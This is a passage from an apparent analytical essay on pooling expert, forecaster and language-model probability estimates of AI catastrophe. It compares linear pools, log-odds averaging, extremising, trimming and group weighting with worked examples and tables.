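The weighted median of 20.5% is the conference's figure after conversion, because the conference has 10 of the 19 units of weight and an entry with more than half the weight is always the weighted median. With equal weights, Rees's 50% accounts for more than a third of the mean. He wrote that the odds of survival were "no better than fifty-fifty", so his 50% is a lower bound that the spreadsheet treats as an estimate.

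The averages look fairly stable in most rows of the table, but this stability is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. The eight figures range from 1.25% to 51.1%, and some concern extinction while others concern existential catastrophe more broadly. The slides suggest reporting several measures of the centre together with the spread, and making the conversions transparent. The spreadsheet shows its conversions clearly enough that anyone can redo the calculations.

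Forecasting sites also have to choose a formula, and the choice can change the result. At one time, the community prediction on Metaculus implied a 12.2% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, while the site's own calculation, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, implied 3.7%.

### Language models as respondents

The largest number of entries in any of these projects came from language models. In November 2026 Kauk took the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to models from many developers, and removed duplicates and specialised systems such as coding or translation models. This left 241 general-purpose language models from 33 developers (17 American, 13 Chinese and 3 from elsewhere). He asked each model AI Impacts' broad question five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. He also asked them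 for the most likely cause of a catastrophe, and 88% of the answers at default settings were loss of control over AI.

The headline median of 10.0% and mean of 10.2% are calculated from one figure per model, the average of its five answers at its default setting. Averaging makes the models look somewhat more alike than single answers would. Kauk's reliability figures imply that with one answer per model, the standard deviation would be nearly 6 percentage points instead of 4.6. The researchers' standard deviation of 23 points would still be about four times as large.

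Every model has equal weight, so a developer with 20 models in the catalogue has 20 times the influence of a developer with one. Developers have about seven models each on average. Old versions count as much as their successors, and the oldest model was released in May 2023. The paper does not list the number of models per developer, but its public data identify each model's developer, so anyone could recompute the result with equal weight for each developer.

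The answer would probably not change much. Suppose that five developers had 25 models each, with a mean of 9%. The other 116 models would then need a mean of 11.5% to produce the overall 10.2%. If each of the 28 smaller developers also averaged 11.5%, equal weight for all 33 developers would give

(5 × 9 + 28 × 11.5) / 33 = 11.1%

This is a fairly lopsided catalogue, and it moves the mean by less than one point, because the models agree so closely.

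Kauk's regressions, which allow for similarities between models from the same developer, put a typical model's estimate between 7.0% for very cheap models and 13.2% for expensive ones. Chinese developers' models gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the gap is about the same as that between 10% and 12%. A few prolific developers may therefore have shifted the headline figure slightly, but they are unlikely to have produced it.

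The choice of what counts as one entry would matter much more if someone pooled the models with people. With each model and person counted once, 241 models and the 1,321 researchers of 2023 have a mean of 15.3%. But the analysed models gave 3,210 valid answers across all settings and runs. If each answer counted as a respondent and the mean of those answers was also 10.2%, the pooled mean would be 11.9%. Headcount is not a useful basis for weighting here, because the entire data collection cost about $35 and an analyst could roughly double the models' weight by spending another $35.

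Such a pool would also count some human opinions twice, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, a dashboard of AI risk forecasts made by AI models, in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several frontier models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

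Every question has a deadline and a measurable threshold. Harford reports that the models' estimate of the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity is less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figure for 2050 is 8.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), contrasts experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with a 25% chance of human extinction attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

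The institute's case for AI forecasters is that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events, and can forecast many outcomes without tiring. Accuracy on these questions is relevant evidence, but the usual doubt remains about forecasts of unprecedented events decades away. The models may also share errors, because they learn from similar text and can find the same articles on the web.

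The project page calls the models an ensemble and refers readers to a white paper, but does not state the formula that combines their forecasts. The formula could change the pooled figure a good deal. If five models' forecasts were 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15%, their mean would be 5% and their median 3%.

A weekly series also needs a rule for replacing models. An ensemble of frontier models has to swap older models for new releases, and Kauk found that more expensive models tend to give higher estimates on his question. If a model that answers 8% replaces one that answers 3% in an ensemble of five, the mean rises by one percentage point even if nothing else has changed. The organisers could detect this by running the old and new models side by side for a week and publishing both figures, so that readers can subtract the jump from the trend.

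## Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

One way to average probabilities is to add them up and divide by their number. Many forecasting researchers instead convert each probability to log-odds, average those, and convert the result back. The two methods can differ a lot for small probabilities. In the opening example of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, one expert puts the chance of an event at 10% and another at 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%.

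Let p_i be person i's probability and w_i that person's weight, with all the weights summing to one. If everyone counts equally, each weight is 1/n. The ordinary weighted average is called the linear pool:

linear pool = Σ w_i × p_i

The alternative averages the log-odds:

pooled log-odds L = Σ w_i × ln( p_i / (1 − p_i) )

pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

This second rule is called the geometric mean of odds, because averaging the logarithms of n odds and then exponentiating is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the n-th root.

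A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest answers before averaging the rest:

trimmed mean = (x₍k+1₎ + … + x₍n−k₎) / (n − 2k)

With k = 0 this is the plain mean, and with as many answers removed as possible it is the median. Finally, extremising takes a pooled probability and moves it further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor d greater than one:

extremised log-odds = d × L

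### The rules applied to the same answers

Groups A and B, the two invented groups of five with median estimates of 0.5% and 20%, show how much the results of these rules can differ. The trimmed mean here drops a tenth of the answers at each end, and the last column gives the geometric mean of odds extremised with d = 1.5.

| People in A | People in B | Linear pool | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Extremised |
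|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 6.8% | 2.9% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 5 | 12.9% | 8.6% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 15 | 18.9% | 16.2% | 10% | 8.4% | 2.7% |

None of the rules corrects for unequal group sizes. From the first row to the last, the geometric mean of odds rises sevenfold and the linear pool less than triples, although nobody's estimate has changed. The mean log-odds of the two groups are −5.38 and −1.39, a gap of 3.99. Moving half of the total weight from A to B adds half of that gap to the pooled log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 7.3. In percentage points, the linear pool moves further, by 12 points compared with 7 for the geometric mean of odds.

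Extremising makes the problem worse. It multiplies the gap between the groups, so the last column rises about nineteenfold. It also lowers every probability in the table, because all of them are below 50%. A "more confident" forecast here is therefore more confident that no catastrophe will happen.

Trimming nearly always lowers the mean when answers are skewed, even though it removes equal numbers of answers from each end. In the first row, it removes two answers of 0.1% from the bottom and answers of 30% and 60% from the top.

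The geometric mean of odds stays close to the median in all three rows because it averages the combined answers in log-odds, where they are roughly symmetrical. They are strongly skewed on the percentage scale. When all the answers are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds equals the linear pool if everybody agrees and is lower otherwise.

The two averages also differ in whose answers affect them most. Suppose one person says 10% and a second, who may have inside knowledge, says 0.1%. If the second person changes their answer to 0.01%, the linear pool barely moves, from 5.05% to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Defenders of the geometric mean count this as an advantage, because they think a tenfold difference in someone's estimate should matter.

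The geometric mean of odds can also go badly wrong. Suppose two surveyors inspect a holiday flat, and one puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50% while the other puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about one in three million, which would make the flat seem safe. The linear pool is 25%, which would justify sleeping elsewhere, as most people would.

### What each rule preserves

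The formal case for the linear pool is that it agrees with itself when outcomes are merged. Suppose two people divide 100% among three outcomes:

| | Extinction caused by AI | Permanent disempowerment by AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Second person | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Geometric pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

Both people put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10%. The linear pool also gives 10%, whether an analyst adds the two outcomes before or after averaging. The geometric pool multiplies the two people's answers for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. It gives 10% if the analyst adds the outcomes first, but 6.2% if the analyst averages first. This difference matters for p(doom) because catastrophe always includes several outcomes, and surveys divide them up differently.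 However, the statistician Dennis Lindley argued in 1983 that requiring both orders to give the same answer is flawed.

Geometric pooling has a different advantage, which Albert Madansky called external Bayesianity in a 1964 RAND memorandum. If people agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, updating their individual estimates before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled estimate. Christian Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that the pooling rules with this property are weighted geometric ones.

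If the two experts at 1% and 10% both learn of evidence that multiplies their odds by ten, their estimates rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, and the geometric mean of the new odds corresponds to 25.1%. Pooling the original odds gives 3.2%, and multiplying the pooled odds by ten also gives 25.1%. The order matters with the linear pool, which gives 30.9% when the update comes before averaging and 36.8% when it comes after.

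Critics reply that the order ought to matter if the weights stay fixed. The expert at 10% had given the evidence a higher probability in advance than the expert at 1%, so its arrival is a reason to trust the first expert more. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The two experts should then have expected it with probabilities of 9.5% and 5.45%. Multiplying their equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives weights of 64% and 36%, and the linear pool of the updated estimates becomes

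0.64 × 52.6% + 0.36 × 9.2% = 36.8%

up to rounding. The linear pool therefore handles evidence consistently too, provided that the analyst also updates the weights. The geometric pool keeps its consistency only if the weights do not change. I would not call either property decisive, because each depends on what the analyst thinks the answers represent.

The choice between the two averages can also depend on how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better on both. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and you know nothing about them. Whether or not the event happens, averaging their forecasts scores better than picking one at random would on average. The largest guaranteed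 improvement is 0.04 on the Brier score, from the linear pool of 30%, and 0.11 on the log score, from the geometric mean of odds, 25%.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat small probabilities. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score, but if the event occurs, the log score penalises the 0.01% estimate far more. Someone who thinks the difference between those estimates is important has a reason to prefer averaging log-odds.

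### Zeros and other extreme answers

The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero under the geometric mean of odds, whatever the other respondents answer. A single answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%. If a group contains both, the geometric mean is undefined.

The 5th percentile of answers to AI Impacts' broad question in 2023 was 0%, so at least one researcher in twenty answered exactly zero. The geometric mean of odds across all the answers would therefore be zero, even though the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

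Many of these people probably meant "too small to bother with", and analysts usually drop such answers or replace them with a small number. The choice of replacement can matter. If an eleventh person joins the ten in groups A and B and says zero, these are the options:

| Treatment of the zero | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Drop the answer | 3.3% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Replace it with one in a million | 1.3% |
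| Keep it | 0% |

The linear pool is 11.7% if the zero stays, and replacing the zero with either small number barely changes it. The choice of replacement affects the pooled log-odds less in larger groups. If a share z of respondents say zero, making the replacement ten times smaller lowers the pooled log-odds by about 2.3 × z. With 5% of respondents at zero, that reduces the pooled odds by about 11%.

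The individual forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also include zeros. The table gives annual risks for 2023 to 2100, calculated from each participant's estimate for the whole period, and the averages exclude the zeros.

| Cause of extinction | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.0055% | 7 of 163 |
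| Nuclear war | 0.0208% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% | 10 of 161 |
| Natural causes except disease | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% | 9 of 159 |

For AI, the mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds, and for natural causes it is 179 times. Including the seven estimates of zero would lower the mean for AI only from 0.120% to 0.115% and move the median by three or four places in the ranking, but it would reduce the geometric mean of odds to zero. Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, so excluding them removes some of the strongest sceptics and slightly reduces that group's share of the total.

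Converting total risks to annual risks before averaging changes the result under both methods. If one person puts the total risk over 78 years at 1% and another at 90%, the mean is 45.5%. Converting both to annual risks, averaging those and converting back gives 68%. The same conversion lowers the geometric mean of odds from 23% to 14%. An analyst therefore has to choose the period before pooling and report it.

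Trimming is another way to limit the influence of extreme answers. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members have strong records on public forecasting sites, published its estimates of AI risk. The group removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

Eleven members estimated the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe first prevents advanced AI from being built. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The aggregate was 25% without the lowest and highest answers, and would be about 27% with them. Trimming made little difference here because those two answers were about equally far from the rest on the log-odds scale.

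The choice of members mattered much more. To reduce the effect of a shared outlook, Samotsvety gave a separate aggregate of 14% for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. If trimming had little effect among those five as well, the other six must have had a geometric mean of odds of roughly 40%.

For a second question, members estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence is developed by 2070. Artificial general intelligence was defined as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. The aggregate was 38% for all eleven and 23% for the five. Both splits are based on very few people, and most members had read or skimmed the same report on AI risk, which the group discussed over a few weekly meetings. The separate figures are still useful because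 a reader who saw only the 25% could not tell how much it depended on who was in the group.

### People and possible worlds

The choice of average was central to a dispute in 2022. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same simulated results was about 9.6%.

Bates used a model in which a catastrophe requires six steps. For example, aligning AI must prove hard, and AI systems that seek power must go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, and asked them for the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that their odds could be calculated. As a result, an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than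 one of 100%.

Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the risk in one possible world. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Multiplying produces this pattern because one very low answer makes the product small whatever the other answers are. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products.

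Several readers objected that the geometric mean of odds is the wrong average for possible worlds. Suppose a careless electrician wired half the houses in a district and a competent one wired the other half. A house wired by the first has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and one wired by the second has a 1% chance. Among 1,000 houses, an insurer should expect 250 + 5 = 255 fires a year, so a buyer who cannot tell who did the wiring faces a risk of 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would not collect enough to cover the claims.

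The simulation shows the same problem. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe. This is already more than 1.6%.

Averaging over people differs from averaging over possible worlds. Suppose two inspectors examine the same house, and one says 50% and the other 1%. They are describing the same wiring, and each may have seen something the other missed, so it is reasonable to treat their reports as evidence and combine them on the log-odds scale. But if you are sure that one inspector is right and the other is completely mistaken, and you cannot tell which, there are again two possible worlds and the linear pool is correct.

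The essay's simulation treats disagreement between respondents as uncertainty about which world we live in. One critic suggested handling the two separately, first pooling the respondents' answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, then describing the remaining uncertainty about each step as a distribution, and finally taking the arithmetic mean over the results.

Mixing answers from different respondents also had a large effect. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a probability of 10%, and a pessimist gives each of them 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean of the products falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Most of these products combine optimism about some steps with pessimism about others, a view that neither respondent holds.

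Bates later checked this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step drawn from a random respondent | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together almost doubles the mean. The four figures differ by a factor of eleven and come from the same 42 questionnaires. (Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows would not match exactly even if the answers to different steps were unrelated.)

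I think the critics are right about the 1.6%. It describes the middle of the simulated distribution, and nobody should use it as the probability of catastrophe that the model implies. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that the shape of the distribution matters more than any summary of it. That point still holds, since a homeowner at 25.5% would pay to find out which electrician did the wiring in order to choose between doing nothing and moving out. But until the homeowner finds out, the premium should reflect 25.5%.

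### Why extremise, and away from what

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why an average of forecasts is often too cautious. Their transformation of a pooled probability p is

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. They illustrate it with a = 2.5. Applied to the linear pool of groups A and B at equal sizes, it would turn 12.9% into 0.8%.

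Random errors pull the mean of the probabilities towards 50% because the probability scale is bounded. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most ten points but downwards by as much as 90. The median does not have this problem, and the mean of the log-odds arguably does not either.

The other reason, which applies to all three, is that a forecaster who knows only part of the evidence sensibly stays closer to 50% than that part alone would suggest. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. Baron and colleagues model this as each forecaster multiplying their log-odds by a number c below one, which the analyst can undo by multiplying by a = 1/c. If everyone in the group already has all the evidence, a should be 1. In some data, Baron and colleagues found that the best value was below 1 because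 the original judgements were much too extreme.

In this model forecasters hold back towards 50%, which is a natural starting point for a question such as who will win a two-party election. It is a strange one for human extinction. The more precise rule, according to the paper *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, is to move the average directly away from a prior probability, meaning the estimate people would have given before they saw their own evidence. If b is the log-odds of that prior, then

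extremised log-odds = b + d × (L − b)

With a prior of 50%, b is zero and this reduces to the simpler formula. With a low prior, extremising can raise a small probability. Suppose two people each reach 10% from independent evidence. If they both started at 1%, each has evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by 121, so the combined probability is 55%. If they both started at 50%, each has evidence that divides the odds by nine, and the combined probability is 1.2%. If they had the same evidence, the combined probability is still 10%.

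The geometric mean of odds for groups A and B at equal sizes is 3.3%. Extremising it with the same factor of 1.5 gives very different results, depending on the assumed prior:

| Prior | Result with d = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 16.4% |

An analyst can therefore justify anything from under 1% to over 16% from the same answers. There is no record of past extinctions caused by AI from which to take the prior, and respondents might not agree on one. This seems to me a strong reason not to extremise p(doom) at all.

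### Accuracy on questions with known answers

For ordinary forecasting questions, there is good evidence that the choice of rule affects accuracy. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared several methods using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. An extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of these. Without extremising, the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median, but worse than some more complicated methods.

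In an older experiment, from 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. His participants' probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results. When all the estimates are between 10% and 90%, the results typically differ by no more than three percentage points.

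Metaculus provides a larger set of questions. Around the end of 2021 it had 899 yes-or-no questions with known answers, and these are the scores of several rules on them:

| Rule | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log | Brier, equal weights | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.410 |
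| Linear pool, extremised | 0.112 | 0.355 | 0.127 | 0.399 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.350 | 0.126 | 0.391 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 | 0.120 | 0.377 |

The geometric mean of odds scores better than the linear pool in every column, but most of the difference disappears once both are extremised. Forecasters on Metaculus had been underconfident, so any rule that gave more extreme figures was likely to score well, which may explain much of the advantage of log-odds. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to log-odds did.

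The extremised scores also benefit from hindsight. The factors in the fourth and fifth rows, between 1.5 and 1.6, are the ones that worked best on these same questions. In an earlier comparison on 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 made the log score of the geometric mean of odds worse, raising it from 0.370 to 0.386. The last row uses a factor from theory. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2021 that, if each additional forecaster adds less information than the one before, a factor that approaches 1.73 in large groups gives the best guaranteed performance. But the last row still relies on hindsight, because it moves the average away from 36%, the share of these questions that turned out "yes", which nobody knew in advance.

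The advantage was smaller on newer questions. Metaculus' own measure of underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards. On a recent subset of 330 questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.090, the median 0.091 and the linear pool 0.094. One analyst repeatedly chose the extremising factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones. Over the last 200 or so questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the median.

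*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes all-purpose rules, such as simple averaging, from customised rules, which require data on past performance. Extremising by a factor chosen from earlier results is a customised rule, and there are no earlier results for extinction.

The evidence for the all-purpose rules may not apply to estimates of extinction either. More than a third of the Metaculus questions ended in "yes", whereas estimates of extinction are often below 1%. At such low probabilities, the rules differ by factors of ten or more instead of a few percentage points. People probably also disagree about extinction for different reasons. The argument for extremising assumes that they hold different pieces of information. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, sceptics and concerned experts shared their information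 at length, yet the sceptics' median barely moved. The two groups still seem to disagree mostly about how to interpret the same information.

Waiting for extinction forecasts to resolve would not settle which average is best. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives to score them, in which case the outcome is "no" and the lowest estimate gets the best score. A rule that always answered zero would therefore score perfectly. On the answers of groups A and B, the geometric mean of odds would always score better than the linear pool, and its extremised version would score better than both.

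## Weighting people and groups by something other than headcount

If group sizes reflect only who happened to reply, an analyst can ignore them and give every group the same weight. With G groups,

equal-group mean = (μ_1 + μ_2 + … + μ_G) / G

The two invented groups, A and B, have medians of 0.5% and 20% and means of 0.76% and 25%. Their equal-group mean is 12.9%, regardless of how many members each group has.

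An analyst who uses medians must also decide how to combine the groups. One option is to weight the individual answers so that each group has half of the total weight, and then take the median of all the answers, which is 3.5%. Another is to take each group's median first, which gives 0.5% and 20%, and then average the two. Their arithmetic mean is 10.25%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.4%. Any of these results could be reported as "the average with equal weight for each group", so the analyst has to specify which one is meant.

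Under equal-group weighting, how the analyst draws the groups matters as much as group size does under headcount weighting. Suppose the analyst splits B by continent into two groups with the same range of opinions. The members of B now have two thirds of the weight, up from half. Splitting A instead has the opposite effect.

| Groups | Mean | Median of the weighted answers | Average of group medians | Geometric mean of odds of group medians |
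|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12.9% | 3.5% | 10.25% | 3.4% |
| A, and B split in two | 16.9% | 10% | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| B, and A split in two | 8.8% | 1% | 7.0% | 1.8% |

The weighted median goes from 1% to 10%, the same range as when one group had three times as many respondents as the other.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 89 superforecasters made up 53% of the participants. An analyst who weighted groups equally would give them 50% of the weight if all 80 experts formed one group, but only 17% if each of the five kinds of expert formed its own. The organisers sorted the experts to compare them, and that purpose doesn't make five the right number of expert groups for an average.

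Weighting groups equally makes sense if the members of each group mostly share the same errors, so that a thousand of them provide little more evidence than fifty. It also requires the groups to have different sources of error, which may not be true of groups split by continent.

### The cost in precision

Equal weights for unequal groups also make the result noisier, because it then depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted respondents who would provide the same precision. If w_i is the weight of person i,

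n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Suppose that groups of 1,000 and 50 people get half of the weight each. Every member of the large group has a weight of 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005, and every member of the small group has 0.5/50, or 0.01, which is 20 times as much. The weights sum to one, so

n_eff = 1 / (1,000 × 0.0005² + 50 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.00525 = 190

The survey collected 1,050 answers, but its weighted mean is only as precise as a simple mean of 190. If the answers varied as much as they did in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with a standard deviation of 23 points, weighting would raise the standard error of the mean from 0.7 to 1.7 points. Recruiting more people to the large group would hardly help, because the effective sample size of two equally weighted groups can never exceed four times the size of the smaller one. Here it would stay below 200 even if the large group had a million members.

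Kish's formula treats everyone's answers as equally variable, which is often wrong for p(doom). If the 1,000 people resemble group A and the 50 resemble group B, the standard error of the equal-group mean is about 1.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from B, whose answers range from 5% to 60%. If the 1,000 resemble B and the 50 resemble A, it is about 0.3 points. The formula gives an effective sample size of 190 in both cases. It is a useful warning about uneven weights, but when the raw answers are available, it is better to calculate the standard error from them.

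### Weights from a target population

An analyst who wants to describe a population can give each group its share of that population. If π_g is the known share of group g, each of its respondents gets the weight

w_i = π_g / (n_g / N)

In the imaginary field of AI researchers, builders are 90% of the field and 60% of the replies, so each builder counts 1.5 times. Danger specialists are 10% of the field and 40% of the replies, so each counts a quarter. The weighted mean is

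(60 × 1.5 × 1% + 40 × 0.25 × 10%) / 100 = 1.9%

which is the field's true mean. The effective sample size falls from 100 to 73, a modest price for removing an error of 2.7 points.

This works because the builders who replied hold the same opinion as those who did not. If worried builders had been more likely to reply, the builders' mean would be too high, and a weight of 1.5 would give that error more influence. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) illustrates this limitation. Kim estimated how many Koreans in each of 14 groups, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube. One of the methods was raking, which adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches known population totals. Kim points out that raking to sex and age alone leaves every group's estimate unchanged, because all members of a group get the same adjustment,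 and therefore added education. With the smallest samples, raking sometimes could not match the totals.

Kim could take the totals from an official household panel, but nobody has an equivalent for AI experts. Doctors in many countries must join a register, so a researcher can compare those who answered a survey with everyone on the register. No institution licenses AI experts, and researchers instead make lists based on their own definitions. AI Impacts' list of authors includes a student who contributed to one paper but leaves out an engineer who trains frontier models at a company and does not publish. It also leaves out many people who study AI policy or the history of technology, whose knowledge may be just as relevant to whether a catastrophe happens.

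People who disagree about who belongs on the list of experts are also disagreeing about how much weight each group gets, which directly affects the result. If danger specialists were 1% of the field, the field's mean estimate would be 1.1%. If they were 10%, it would be 1.9%, and at 30% it would be 3.7%.

Once an organisation has chosen a list of people to survey, it can at least correct for what it knows about them. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied to AI Impacts at 84% of the average rate. Suppose, as before, that they were a third of the respondents and 55% of them put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 43% of everyone else. Dividing their share by 0.84 raises it from 33% to 40%. The overall proportion at 10% or more then rises from 47% to 48%, so the median stays below 10%. Correcting for prior concern about AI would probably matter more, but lists of authors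 don't include that information.

### Random-effects weights

Headcount and equal-group weighting are the two ends of a scale, and meta-analysts, who combine the results of separate studies, have a standard way to choose a point between them. They treat the mean of a group as differing from an overall mean for two reasons. Its members are a limited sample, which produces an error with variance σ²/n_g, where σ² is the variance of answers within the group. The group may also have a different typical opinion, and the variance of those true typical opinions across groups is τ². The random-effects weight of a group is

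w_g = 1 / (σ²/n_g + τ²)

rescaled so that all the weights sum to one.

The next table uses log-odds, with σ² = 4, so a person's odds typically differ from their group's average by a factor of about seven. The large group has 1,000 members and an average corresponding to 1%, and the small group has 50 members and an average corresponding to 10%.

| τ² | Weight of the large group relative to the small | Pooled estimate |
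|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 6.4 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1.02 to 1 | 3.2% |

When τ² = 0, all groups share one true opinion, each answer carries the same amount of information, and weights are proportional to headcount. As τ² grows, group size matters less, because a thousand answers from one group give a precise estimate of that group's opinion but little information about the others. A between-group variance of 0.05 reduces the ratio of weights from 20 to 2.4, even though groups then typically differ from the overall mean by only about 25% in their odds. The known groups differ by far more than that. Random-effects weights will be nearly equal whenever groups have clearly different opinions and each has at least a few dozen members.

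The method also makes the pooled estimate much less certain. With τ² = 0, the 95% interval around the 1.1% estimate runs from about 1.0% to 1.3%. With τ² = 4, the interval around the 3.2% estimate runs from 0.2% to 35%. The narrow interval is right only if the two groups have the same typical opinion, which is very hard to believe given the gap between 1% and 10%.

Even the wide interval is too confident, because it takes τ² as known and analysts have to estimate it from the groups themselves. Two groups provide a single difference from which to do so. Here the difference is 2.40 in log-odds, and the usual estimate is half its square minus the average sampling variance:

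estimate of τ² = 2.40² / 2 − (0.004 + 0.08) / 2 = 2.8

If the true opinions of groups follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ² runs from about 0.5 to about 2,900. Five groups would narrow this to between roughly a third of the estimate and eight times it, and ten groups to between half and three times. The weights barely change over any of these ranges, since they are close to equal once τ² reaches 0.5. The width of the interval around the pooled figure does change, so a survey with two or three groups cannot provide a reliable measure of the uncertainty in its average. If a few small groups happen to give similar means, the estimate of τ² can also come out at zero, which returns the analyst to headcount weights and makes the interval too narrow.

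A deeper problem is that it is unclear what the pooled figure refers to. In medicine, a random-effects mean estimates a drug's average effect across hospitals like those in the trials. For p(doom), it would estimate the average opinion across groups like superforecasters and conference authors, and nobody can say which other groups belong on that list. Splitting one group in two also gives its opinions more influence, as it does under equal weights.

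Random effects are more convincing as a way to improve the estimate for each group. The analyst pulls a small group's mean towards the overall mean, by an amount that depends on its size:

adjusted mean = B_g × (group mean) + (1 − B_g) × (overall mean), where B_g = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_g)

With σ² = 4 and τ² = 1, partial pooling gives a group's own mean 93% of the weight in its estimate if the group has 50 members, but only 56% if it has five. Kim's comparison provides good evidence for the method. With samples of 50 to 800 people, a partial-pooling model was the most accurate of the methods that used only the sample, and with 100 respondents it did about as well as separate group averages did with 400. But Kim had 14 groups, and media use changes fairly smoothly with age, so data from one age group helps to estimate media use in neighbouring ones. It is less clear how much the answers of 59 summit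 attendees help to estimate those of 88 superforecasters. The model's intervals also contained the true value less often than they should have.

### Weights from past accuracy

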